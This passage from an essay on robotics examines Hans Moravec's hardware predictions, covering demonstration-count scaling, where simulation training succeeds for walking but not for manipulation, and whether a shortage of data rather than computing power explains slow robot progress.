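P is the clearance, m and n are constants for that success rate, and c is the tightest clearance that the system can approach. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimeters. Under the formula, reducing the clearance from 10 millimeters to 5 takes about eight times as many demonstrations for a 50% success rate, but more than a thousand times as many for 90%. The number of demonstrations grows without limit as the clearance nears 2.35 millimeters. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist lowered c. If real robots behave the same way, a company that adds data without changing its sensors will eventually get almost no improvement for its money.

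### Where simulation works

Compute can replace recorded data if a simulator is accurate enough. Understanding AI reports that nearly every humanoid company teaches its robots to walk in simulation. A virtual robot practices by reinforcement learning over millions of attempts, and engineers copy the result into a real machine. Figure, a humanoid maker, says it obtained years of simulated practice in a few hours. Another company, Skild, trained a four-legged robot for a thousand simulated years, and it kept walking even when engineers sawed its legs in half.

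This is close to the rehearsal Moravec planned for his monkey generation, and it arrived within the decade he predicted. For walking, faster computers did much of what he expected.

Simulation works much less well for handling objects. Tiny errors in friction or contact shape can determine whether a gripper holds a glass or drops it. A robot that starts with random movements may also never succeed by chance, and so learn nothing. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand needed 50 hours of training to learn to hammer a nail, even with partial credit for steps such as touching the hammer. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours.

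Some researchers expect robotics to overcome this limit. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that robots will follow language models, learning first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. The Allen Institute for AI trained a robot entirely in 94,200 simulated settings and then got it to put an apple on a plate, but the institute avoided cloth, food and tight insertions because simulators handle them badly.

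### Whether data excuses the thesis

The lag in robotics refutes the reading that faster hardware is sufficient for capable robots. Moravec named a computing speed at which a robot could do almost any simple chore that someone had programmed. Robots had that speed by 2005, but nobody has written the programs. This reading fails even if the main constraint was data, because faster computers were not enough if robots also needed data that nobody had.

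A defender could answer that Moravec's speeds were for running a robot's software, and that finding the software takes far more computing power. Moravec allowed for this by imagining factory computers a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots. For the lizard-level robot, that means 5 trillion instructions a second. In 2005, Blue Gene/L was about fifty times faster than that.

The stronger defense is that collecting and using the data also depended on better hardware and methods. At $20 an hour, half a million hours of recordings would cost $10 million in wages, half the price of one of the supercomputers Moravec described in 1998. But Generalist's recordings fill dozens of petabytes, tens of thousands of times the memory of the largest machine of that time, and no one then had a network that could have learned from them. Xiaomi and NVIDIA both started with models already trained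 on images and text, so researchers had much less reason to pay for recordings before such models existed. This supports Moravec's weaker claim that software eventually follows hardware, though the software came more than a decade after the first robots had the computing speed he asked for.

Hardware still limits legged robots controlled directly by language models. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control of a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while current language models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers had to pause the simulation while the models computed each move. A chip a few hundred times faster would help these models immediately, but it wouldn't be enough, because they mostly failed even with the simulation paused.
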